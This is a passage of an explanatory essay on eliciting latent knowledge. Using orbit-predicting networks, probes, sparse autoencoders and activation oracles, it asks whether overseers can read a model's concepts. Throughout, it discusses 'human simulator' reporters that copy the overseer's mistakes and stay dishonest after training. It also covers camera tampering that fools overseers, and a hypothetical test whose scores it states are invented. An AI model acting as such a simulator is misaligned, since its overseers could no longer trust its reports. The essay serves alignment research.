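This is a plausible account of the original network, because Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which makes every orbit in their data an exact ellipse. Their simulator computed positions without calculating a force, by solving Kepler's equation, the rule that E − e sin E grows steadily. But Liu and colleagues found the orbit-shape variables in new networks that they trained with continuous inputs and a single star mass. They examined only the map of space in the original network, and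 nobody has shown that it fits ellipses.

The public summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for the ICML conference is more critical of Kepler's description than Liu's post is. According to the summary, networks without the right assumptions often learn a strategy that predicts well but "does not reflect the true physical mechanism". For a single planet and a star of known mass, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions are equivalent, as the conversion between orbit shape and force showed. When three bodies of similar mass pull on one another, Newton's law still holds, but ellipses no longer describe the motion. Liu therefore suggests training networks on more varied kinds of motion if people want them to learn Newton's theory.

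### What a failed search tells an overseer

In the network with a context of 100, a probe for force gives an R² of only 0.9, but a probe for the shape of the orbit gives 0.998. This network also forecasts better than the one in which force scores 0.999. An overseer who knew Newton's mechanics but had never heard of Kepler's ellipses would probe only for force. They might conclude that the network models gravity only roughly, and would miss its precise and correct description of the orbit.

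The overseer could try to make the network use familiar terms by shortening its context. That worked here but made the forecasts worse, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy would choose the longer context. Liu and colleagues also knew to try a context of 2 because they already had the form of Newton's law.

The failure to find Newton's laws in the original orbit network has at least three possible explanations, so it doesn't establish that the network has a coherent foreign theory. The network may use Kepler's description, it may rely on rules of thumb that work only for familiar orbits, or it may compute something close to force that fine-tuning did not use. Vafa and colleagues favour rules of thumb. In the board game Othello, they found that networks tend to treat different positions as alike if they allow the same legal moves, which is enough to predict a legal move but not to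 reconstruct the board. They have no comparable evidence about the orbit network.

A network trained on taxi rides shows how such a question can be settled. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The best one chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but a street map reconstructed from its routes was full of streets that do not exist. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a faithful map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. The illegal turns occurred mostly because the network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and another intersection's pattern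 can override it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections in two other taxi networks, which had learned from shortest routes or noisy versions of them. This is better evidence that a map is missing than a failed search alone would be, because the method had already succeeded on a similar network. Before overseers take a failed search as a sign that a model lacks a concept, they should likewise show that the search works on a comparable model that has it.

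The force test is also a warning about training a reporter. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a good predictor on labels for a small share of cases and relied on it to generalize to the rest, much as overseers would train a reporter on cases that people can judge. Its answers on the other cases were wrong, even though the labels were correct and no deception was involved.

### Decodable is not the same as used

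A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's activations, and used if the network's output depends on it. A probe can show only that a quantity is decodable, which is sometimes weak evidence that the network computes the quantity, because the probe can do the calculation itself. For example, when every star has the same mass, the force depends only on the planet's position. A flexible enough probe could therefore compute the force from the activations of any network that stores the position, even if the network never computes a force.

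Linear probes are less prone to this problem but not free of it. On a single circular orbit, the force is the planet's position relative to the star multiplied by a negative constant, so a linear probe for force could score perfectly on a network that stores only positions. This may explain part of the 0.9 score for force in the Keplerian network. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of the state may be decodable from the same network, and a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses.

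A network can get the physics wrong even when probes can decode the state from it perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave a planning program the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the rule that predicts the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the program got worse at the task as the noise increased.

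The researchers found a related problem in trained agents. Some did well at simple tasks even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. To find out what one of them, TD-MPC2, relied on, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its internal forecasts alone. Performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply for the versions that work from camera images, because the removed parts had been compensating for the bad forecasts.

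Training a network to make a quantity decodable also does not show whether the network uses it. Christou and colleagues trained some of their orbit networks to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of their forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, even though the part that reports angular momentum plays no role in forecasting, which suggests that the networks had learned to use angular momentum. But in a later comparison, angular momentum beat a non-constant control quantity in only three of five training runs, so some of the benefit may come from having any extra physical target.

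The direct way to test whether a network uses a quantity is to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes as it should. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the taxi network. They replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the network chose the turn that leads to the destination from there. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they used patterns for random intersections.

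The orbit networks allow an equally precise test. Adding 1 to the force in the x direction should move the next x by about Δt², according to the formula for the next position. That is 0.04 for the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used. In the Keplerian network, changing the stored shape should move the forecast onto the matching ellipse. Liu and colleagues report only linear probes. The network with a context of 2 probably uses the force, since that is nearly all it has to work out from two positions. It is not known whether the network with a context of 100 uses the ellipse that the probes recovered to produce its forecast.

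## Can a translator be found without knowing what to look for?

So far, researchers can only partly find a translator without knowing what to look for. Several methods can pick out quantities inside a network before anyone has named them. But in the physics successes, someone who already knew the physics chose the network's structure, the variables or the comparison that gave the result its meaning. In their discussion of the orbit networks, Liu and colleagues say that a probe works only if researchers know in advance what to look for. They could look for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had described both. Nobody has a list of the concepts to look for in a superhuman model. Liu and colleagues suggest adding an "interpreter" network, or a symbolic regression component, that would search a model's internal state for simple relationships and write them out as laws. This would be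 a form of blind translation, which means finding a translation map with no known pairs of matching terms to start from.

### Formulas for parts of a network

Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, extracted a force law from a network that had never received a force as a label. A graph network handles each pair of bodies separately:

1. For each pair, a small network reads the bodies' properties and separation and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
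2. The graph network adds up all the messages that reach a given body.
3. A second small network, φ, converts the total into a change in that body's velocity.

Newton's mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages. Suppose two neighbours send a body the messages e₁ and e₂ and exert the forces f₁ and f₂ on it. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, then φ(e₁) = f₁ and φ(e₂) = f₂ when each neighbour acts alone. When both act, the forces add, so φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂). This makes φ linear. If each message also has exactly as many numbers as space has dimensions, it must be the force after some rotation or stretching.

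The researchers tested this on simulated bodies that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Symbolic regression on the first number in the message returned

(0.46 m₂Δy − 1.55 m₂Δx) / r²,

where m₂ is the neighbour's mass and Δx and Δy are the separations. The two components of the true force are proportional to m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r², so the network had stored a mixture of them.

Searching one part of the network at a time also makes the search feasible. If each of two parts could be any of a billion formulas, searching them separately means checking two billion candidates, while searching for the combined formula means checking a billion times a billion.

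*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the message length has to be set correctly in advance. It compares short messages with messages of 100 numbers, with and without a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers towards zero. The table gives the R² between the main message numbers and a linear combination of the true force components.

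| Simulated force, in two dimensions | 100 numbers, no penalty | 2 numbers | 100 numbers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

For gravity and springs, the penalty removed the need to know the number of dimensions. It failed for charges, and someone who did not know the law of electric force could not have told from the messages alone that there was a simple law to find.

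The same method has also produced a formula that was new to cosmologists. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict the density around each halo from the properties of its neighbours. On a simulation with 215,854 halos, the extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. When the researchers left the densest fifth of the halos out of training, the formula was also more accurate on them than the network it came from, with an error of 0.089 against 0.142. This is a real discovery, but the formula relates masses and distances, so it didn't require a concept that cosmologists lacked.

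*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) moved from simulations to 30 years of data on 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. A graph network learned both the interaction between bodies and one unknown number for each body. Symbolic regression on the interaction returned Newton's law of gravitation. The learned numbers matched the true masses with an average error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses. A body's own mass cancels out of its response to gravity, so it has to be inferred from the body's pull on others. The largest errors were therefore for bodies that barely pull on anything else in the data, such as Venus.

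The researchers say they had to assume force = mass × acceleration and Newton's third law, and they built both into the network. Because of the first, the network divides each body's total message by the body's number, which makes that number a mass. They write that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. Without this structure, there may be no obvious place to apply the search for a formula. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had no component reserved for the interaction between two bodies, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave five unrelated formulas.

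The search also favours concepts that are simple to write in familiar operations. The program used in 2020 selects the formula that most reduces the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity, and it measures complexity by counting operations that people find basic, such as addition and division. A concept that is simple for a network but awkward to write in those operations would score badly. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that searching for a whole law in one step often gives long formulas with no physical meaning. Their method instead builds a law from simpler ones, and it retraces the route from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation. But each step must have a clear physical meaning, which again assumes that people can recognise the concepts along the way.

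### Features that nobody chose

Sparse autoencoders need no list of variables. The usual motivation for them, which *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (2026) explains, is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can store far more features than it has dimensions by letting their patterns overlap. In symbols, a sparse autoencoder separates them by rewriting a list of activations h as

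h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_m f_m,

where b is a constant, the f's are the features and only a few of the z's differ from zero for any one input. Training requires only activations, with no labels.

The most instructive physics result comes from *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026). IceCube detects neutrinos with light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. A transformer called PolarBERT summarises each flash of light in 256 numbers, and a final component, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, of which about 16 are active for a typical event. Rebuilding the summary from these features moved the estimated direction by only 0.65° on average, so the features preserve nearly all the information the direction head uses.

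Many of the features had a clear physical meaning, such as event brightness or signal quality. The researchers confirmed these meanings on separate data and in autoencoders trained from other random starting points. When they removed the named features, the estimate of the neutrino's direction hardly changed. The direction head was most sensitive to a single direction in the 256-dimensional space, which has no simple physical name. An overseer who stopped after naming the features would have had an accurate list of things that PolarBERT represents, but almost no idea of how it estimates the neutrino's direction.

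The researchers also trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be, and this head did depend on named features such as brightness and signal quality. When they kept only the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2°, compared with 20.2° when they selected events by the best single detector measurement.

The names came from comparing features with quantities that physicists already measure. *Sparse probes and murky physics* needed such a comparison even before naming, because it ranked Walrus's features by their relation to enstrophy, the measure of swirling, to decide which to inspect. A feature that Walrus used for something unrelated to enstrophy would have ranked near the bottom. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns. That is sensible if the output is a list of candidates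 to investigate, but investigating them takes most of the effort.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) tried a compromise on the early language models BERT and ELMo. Researchers gave a classifier only yes-or-no labels and made it reach each answer by sorting the example into one of several unnamed subclasses. Some of the subclasses matched known categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as large versus small numbers, were not in the linguists' labels. A physicist could try the same with orbits, labelling only whether a comet returns or escapes and then examining how the classifier divides each group. Someone still has to choose the yes-or-no question, but that takes much less knowledge than listing every variable.

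### Matching two representations without a dictionary

If one representation is already understood, an overseer could try to fit the other onto it by shape alone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) does this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models assign to pieces of text. It trains a translator on embeddings from two models, with no text in common between the two sets. The translator's outputs should be indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, translating there and back should return the original, and embeddings that start close together should stay close together. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

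This approach can fail for a mass on a spring. If position and velocity are measured in units that make them swing over the same range, the points (position, velocity) from many oscillations of different sizes fill a round disc. A network might store the same two numbers, rotated by an unknown angle. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so the overseer cannot work out the angle from its shape. The dynamics condition rules out mirror images, in which the mass would move backwards in time, but it allows every rotation, since each one puts the mass some fraction of a cycle ahead. If a wall stops the mass on one side, the disc has a flat edge, and the overseer can use it to find the angle.

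Real data are full of such irregularities, which is probably why the method works on text. It still relies on the two models having seen similar situations in similar proportions. A more serious limit for oversight is that a concept people lack has no counterpart in the representation they understand, but a translator that has to make the two clouds look alike will still map it to something there.

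### Asking a model to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. They write a question with a few placeholder tokens in front of it, then add the recorded activations v to the copy's own activations h at those places, scaled to the same size:

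h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

They trained the copy on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and guessing the words just before or after the activations. The last task needs no human labels.

The oracles could then report some things that appear nowhere in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method of reading the internals did so 4% of the time. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for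 Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that alone. In the vault, the equivalent would be an oracle that reconstructs the camera picture and describes it.

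These tests were on language models. The method would be harder to apply to an orbit predictor, because a copy of the predictor can't process English. Researchers would instead have to train a language model to interpret the predictor's unfamiliar activations, using examples with known descriptions. Writing the training questions would again require a list of quantities. With an oracle, the overseer doesn't have to build a new probe for each question, and the oracle might combine familiar words to describe something that has no name. But it is a reporter in ARC's sense, and it is similarly uncertain which of several rules it has learned from the cases that people could label.

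### Watching concepts form

The history of a concept can provide clues that the finished network does not. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and everyone since has learned the word from earlier speakers. Similarly, researchers could interpret a model early in training, when it is simpler, and follow each concept as training continues. They would also know what data came next, so if the next batch contained the first double stars, they could watch for a representation of a second star.

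Some evidence from physics suggests that concepts can be followed in this way. Cranmer and colleagues plotted their network's messages during training and saw them gradually become a rotated version of the force. Liu and colleagues tracked how well networks trained on sine waves had learned a map of position. With only 10,000 training tokens, the map improved at first, then got worse as the networks began to memorise their data. A concept can therefore be clearer partway through training than at the end, which is a reason to save intermediate versions of a network.

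In both cases the researchers knew which quantity to plot. With tracking, they need to identify a concept only once, when it is easiest to recognise. Tracking helps less with concepts that appear only after the model has overtaken people, because these have no earlier, simpler version that anyone understood. It could also fail if the model reorganises its concepts abruptly, as physicists did when they gave up caloric.

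### When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

All of these methods would have an easier task if capable models tended to use the same concepts as people. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that its concepts are translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, or latents, which may be quite different. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

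- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ tell you nothing more about each other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either part alone is enough to work out Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A camera and a pressure plate in the vault give a small example. The camera records whether the diamond is there and whether the lights flicker. The plate records whether the diamond is there and whether a lorry is passing. If flickers and lorries are unrelated, "the diamond is there" is a natural latent: either instrument reveals it, and once it is known, nothing else connects the two records. Bob might describe the vault atom by atom. But if his variables fully explain why the camera and the plate agree, anyone who knows the values of those variables can work out whether the diamond is there. Otherwise, part of the agreement would remain unexplained.

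According to the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent satisfying mediation he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part follows because X₁ and X₂ each trivially satisfy mediation, so Bob could use either one as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

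Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If mediation holds to within ε_med bits and redundancy to within ε_red bits, someone who knows Bob's latent is left with at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, so ε_red is 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the bias is therefore left with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

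This bound is an average, which is a weakness for oversight. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of all nights, and a thief fools the camera one night in a million. The deception adds only about 0.00002 bits to the uncertainty, so the diamond's presence still counts as an almost perfectly natural latent. But on that one night the camera doesn't show whether the diamond is there, and a translation can be wrong about it without noticeably affecting the bound.

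Whether a concept meets the conditions also depends on how the agents divide up the world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂. Suppose these are two stretches of the same planet's orbit around a star of known mass, many years apart, with the exact gap uncertain. Either stretch is enough to determine the shape of the ellipse, and once the shape is known, the planet's place in one stretch doesn't help predict its place in the other. The shape is therefore a natural latent. The force at a given moment is not, because it can't be worked out from the other stretch. For this division of the data, the theorem guarantees a translation of Kepler's variables but not of Newton's force. Two neighbouring moments share much more, including the planet's rough position and the rough strength of the star's pull, so dividing the data that way favours different concepts.

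### Do capable models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think much convergence already happens in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Natural latents might explain why. They contain the least information that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to store them. In the standard example, a gas in a sealed container, any small region reveals the gas's temperature, and distant regions share almost no other information.

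*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For their main evidence, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close neighbours in one model were also neighbours in the other. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 is full agreement. The paper leaves open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

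Models of matter are a better test for physics, because they are not trained on captions or photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas written as text, while others take the positions of atoms in space. On structures similar to their training data, the most accurate models had closely related representations, while the weaker models' representations differed from theirs and from one another's. On very different structures, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information.

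The first result supports convergence. In the second, the models agreed because they had lost the same information, so agreement is not reliable evidence of truth. Comparisons of this kind also use the same inputs for both models, so they can show that two representations are similar but not what either one means. As with the MASS networks, models that give the same correct answers are bound to have something in common.

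Critics of convergence have a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Today's models learn from photographs, text and measurements that people chose to collect, at scales that matter to people, so the models would be expected to learn similar concepts even if other concepts described nature equally well. This objection also applies, though less strongly, to models of matter, because people chose the molecules and the methods of calculation.

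Physics gives the critics some support. When two gases mix, the entropy rises if a physicist counts them as different substances and stays the same if the physicist counts them as one. Each description is correct for someone who can control only the quantities it mentions. An AI that could manipulate a difference people ignore would have good reason to use another description. This does not refute the theorem, which does not establish how often natural latents exist or whether they include the concepts overseers care about.

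### A system that simulates everything

The strongest case against relying on convergence is a thought experiment that alignment researchers have debated online. In it, a predictor simulates the world at the level of quantum fields. It forecasts camera images and human speech better than any model that uses concepts like "diamond" and "person", so nothing in training favors those concepts.

One reply is that the predictor still has to produce outputs. If its task is to predict the next word of a philosopher's book, it has to read words out of the simulated fields, and it gets a lot of practice doing so. It could presumably also predict what a person would say if asked whether a certain group of people counts as a company. If it can always answer as though it understood human concepts, it may not matter that it doesn't use them.

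However, training can check the outputs only while there is something to check them against. The system may have learned to read the philosopher's opinions, the sound waves in the philosopher's study, or the memory of the computer that holds the manuscript. All three give the right words during training, but they give different answers once the philosopher has left the room. The system's perfect physics does not determine which one it will keep using.

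Both sides of the debate accept that such a simulator would require far too much computation to run. Any real system has to compress, so some of its concepts will probably be recognisable, especially those for things like temperature and solid objects. But compression also gives an AI a reason to keep useful concepts that people have never needed, so translation would still be necessary even if some of its concepts matched human ones.

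The theorem applies even to the quantum simulator. The simulator's complete state determines what both the camera and the plate record, so it satisfies mediation, and "the diamond is there" must be a function of that state. But the theorem doesn't give the function's length or a way to find it, so a search that prefers simple translations could still select a human simulator.

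## Would a physics test catch a reporter that only imitates human judgement?

A physics test could catch such a reporter if it included an overseer who is sometimes wrong, but physics experiments on networks usually don't. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their orbit network to report forces, they calculated every label from Newton's law. A reporter that had learned to repeat whatever the labeller believes would have passed, because everything the labeller believed was true. The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only where people are mistaken. Christiano and colleagues note that correct labels for situations that fool people would favour the direct translator. Physicists have those labels for every situation they simulate, but using them removes the difficulty that makes honesty hard to train.

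Researchers can restore the difficulty by withholding labels. They train the reporter on a less informed overseer's answers, using only the cases the overseer gets right, and then score it against the correct answers to the other cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes a related practice called sandwiching, in which a method learns only from people who know less than experts, and researchers judge it against the experts' answers.

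### A hidden third body

In a hypothetical test of this kind, a researcher simulates a star with GM = 1, a visible planet, and a dark body with a tenth of the star's mass. A predictor receives long records of the planet's positions and learns to forecast the next ones. To forecast them well, it has to account for the dark body, much as astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before anyone had identified it through a telescope.

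The stand-in overseer is a short program that models only two-body orbits. The reporter has to answer "Is the net pull on the planet towards the star greater than 0.8?" The overseer measures the planet's distance r from the star and answers yes if 1/r² is greater than 0.8.

| Planet's distance from the star | Dark body's distance from the planet | Net pull towards the star | Correct answer | Overseer's answer |
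|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.44 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.5, on the side away from the star | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.5, on the side facing the star | 0.84 | Yes | No |

The predictor trains on all four kinds of case, since forecasting needs no labels. The reporter trains only on cases like the first two, in which the dark body is at least 10 units away and adds or subtracts at most 0.001. The researcher drops the few cases so close to 0.8 that even this tiny pull would change the answer, which leaves the overseer's labels entirely correct. The last two kinds of case are for scoring. These scores are invented, but they show what the researcher would look for:

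| Reporter | Correct where the overseer is right | Correct where the overseer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 97% | 94% |
| Human simulator | 99% | 3% |
| Reporter confused by unfamiliar cases | 97% | 51% |

A reporter that copies a mistaken overseer gets nearly every yes-or-no question wrong, while one that is only confused gets about half right. The researcher has to report the two columns separately, because an overall score can make the dishonest reporter look slightly better. If the dark body came close in only 2% of test cases, the human simulator would score 97.1% overall and the direct translator 96.9%.

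A low score in the last column could also mean that the predictor never learned about the dark body. To check, the researcher can train a second reporter on correct labels for some of the close encounters. If that reporter also fails, the first reporter's failure is not evidence of imitation. The researcher can also edit the predictor's state to move the dark body but not the planet. The direct translator's answer should then change whenever the pull crosses 0.8, and the human simulator's answer should not.

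Adding correct labels for close encounters to the training data would not rule out every reporter that imitates human judgement. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the vault, in which one person plans the tampering and labels the result, so that the labels are right even when other people would be fooled. They object that the reporter could learn to imitate the best conclusions anyone could reach with human concepts. In the orbit test, the extra labels would eliminate the reporter that imitates a two-body overseer, but a reporter that imitates a three-body overseer would fit all of them. It would fail once the predictor had learned something else, such as drag from a thin gas. However much the labels cover, the researcher must hold out some physics that the predictor has learned and the overseer has not.

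There appears to be no published physics experiment of this form. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It introduces PokeWorld, a simulation built to find out which physical quantities a predictive model stores. In it, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The experiment has no overseer with mistaken beliefs for a reporter to copy, but a researcher could add one, such as a program that assumes objects that look alike have the same mass. One result also shows why the check on the predictor matters. Drag can be recovered from the raw observations, but linear probes recover it only weakly from the models' internal states. A reporter might therefore answer badly about drag because the model holds little information about it to translate.

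### What Friedl and colleagues proved

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns exactly this kind of training, in which an evaluator rewards answers. Let Y be the fact in question, here whether the pull exceeds 0.8. Let o be what the AI observes, and P_A the probabilities that the AI itself assigns. An answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

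An honest answer is therefore the AI's own best guess, and it can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's call is honest but false. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most likely. It generalizes ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

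The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The AI and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and each question names one of them unambiguously.
- The AI is never wrong about what it observes, though it can be wrong about everything else.
- The reward for an answer is 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.
- The AI is "robustly capable", which means that it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation that training covers.

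Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the AI can predict it, so that its best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. The proof also assumes that the answer affects nothing except the reward and that the best way to answer depends on the circumstances. Suppose the two-body overseer labels 10,000 orbits and gets 100 wrong because the dark body is too close. The honest reporter then scores at most 9,900 points, while the evaluation simulator scores 10,000. If the overseer instead mislabelled 10% of cases at random, the correct answer would still be the best guess about each label, so answering honestly would still maximise the expected score.

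Theorem 5.2 deals with an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, "give the most probable answer" and "match the evaluator". The same behaviour is best for both goals in training, but they require different answers in at least one situation outside it. An AI that pursues the second goal therefore looks perfect throughout training and is dishonest afterwards. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it could produce this one.

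Together the theorems show that no amount of correct feedback on answers can assure developers that a system is honest if there is some situation in which the evaluator would be wrong. Theorem 5.2 doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal computation instead of judging its answers. The theorems also don't show that training will usually produce an evaluation simulator, and Theorem 5.2 gives no probability for it. In real training, networks learn some functions much more readily than others, so one kind of reporter may be more likely. A physics test could provide some evidence about this by recording how often training produces each kind under known conditions.

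The theorem assumes shared variables, and this is the main gap between it and the translation problem. If the assumption held in the orbit test, the AI would already have a variable for the net pull on the planet, and the only doubt would be whether the reporter would give its value. A trained network might instead store the shape of an ellipse and the rate at which the dark body distorts it. A reporter for that network could fail because the translation is hard to learn or because imitating the overseer earns the same reward. The researcher could tell these causes apart by running the test twice, once on a simulator that stores the pull explicitly and once on the trained network.

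The difference between honesty and truth also affects how to score the test. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the question, but a real predictor will sometimes be wrong about the dark body, and an honest reporter would then lose points. Training on the truth in such cases may also do harm. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that language models learned to admit their false answers, and that this honesty carried over to questions about hidden objectives. On hard questions that the models consistently got wrong, labels based on the truth largely eliminated this effect, while labels based on the models' beliefs restored much of it. A fair orbit test would therefore score only the cases where the predictor's forecast shows that it has located the dark body correctly.

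### Why simplicity may favour the human simulator

If two reporters earn the same reward, developers might hope to get the honest one by favouring the simpler of the two. ARC's counterexample was the predictor with ever deeper physics. For the question of how many people are in a room, the lengths of the two reporters are roughly

- direct translator: t₁ + t₂ + … + t_n
- human simulator: h

Here t₁ is the length of a definition of "person" in terms of rigid bodies, t₂ the length of a definition of rigid bodies in terms of molecules, t₃ of molecules in terms of atoms, and t₄ of atoms in terms of fields. The simulator's length h stays the same because the simulator reads only the video and the planned actions, which don't depend on the physics the predictor uses.

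Suppose each definition takes 30 pages and h is 100 pages. The translator is then 30 pages long for a predictor that uses rigid bodies, 60 for molecules, 90 for atoms and 120 for fields. A rule that prefers short reporters would select the honest one for the first three predictors and the dishonest one for the fourth, even if all four predictors forecast the same video. Training a separate reporter for each question only delays this outcome, because the definition of even a single concept gets longer with every layer.

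The counterexample is probably too pessimistic about physics, because textbooks define an atom in far less space than anyone would need to describe human judgement. It is stronger for messy mismatches, where no textbook supplies the definitions.

In a toy physics test, however, the problem would appear immediately. The two-body overseer is one line of code that needs only the planet's distance, whereas an honest reporter also has to find the dark body's mass and position, so a preference for simplicity would favour imitation from the start. Failure on this test would be weak evidence about human overseers, who are much harder to imitate, but success would be more impressive. A researcher could make the comparison fairer by using a more complicated overseer. They could then test ARC's argument directly by keeping the overseer and the question fixed and comparing a predictor that tracks whole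 planets with one that tracks each planet as a thousand particles. If reporters switched from the truth to the overseer's answers as the description became finer, that would be the first experimental evidence for the counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalising computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened in the vault, so a translator can partly look the answer up, while a human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for every question. But that reasoning may take little computing time in the cases that training covers. For the two-body overseer, it is one division. An overseer that had to fit an ellipse to hundreds of noisy positions would take longer to imitate.

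"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's computation. The theft settles whether the diamond is gone, but what people will believe depends on everything the camera shows later, so an honest reporter should be able to stop earlier than one that imitates human judgement. In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the reporter can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

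In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One winning proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster at each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. ARC replied that honest answers can jump too, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. Three-body orbits are notorious for this sensitivity. The two-body overseer would do well under such a penalty, because its formula changes smoothly with distance and leaves out the dark body.

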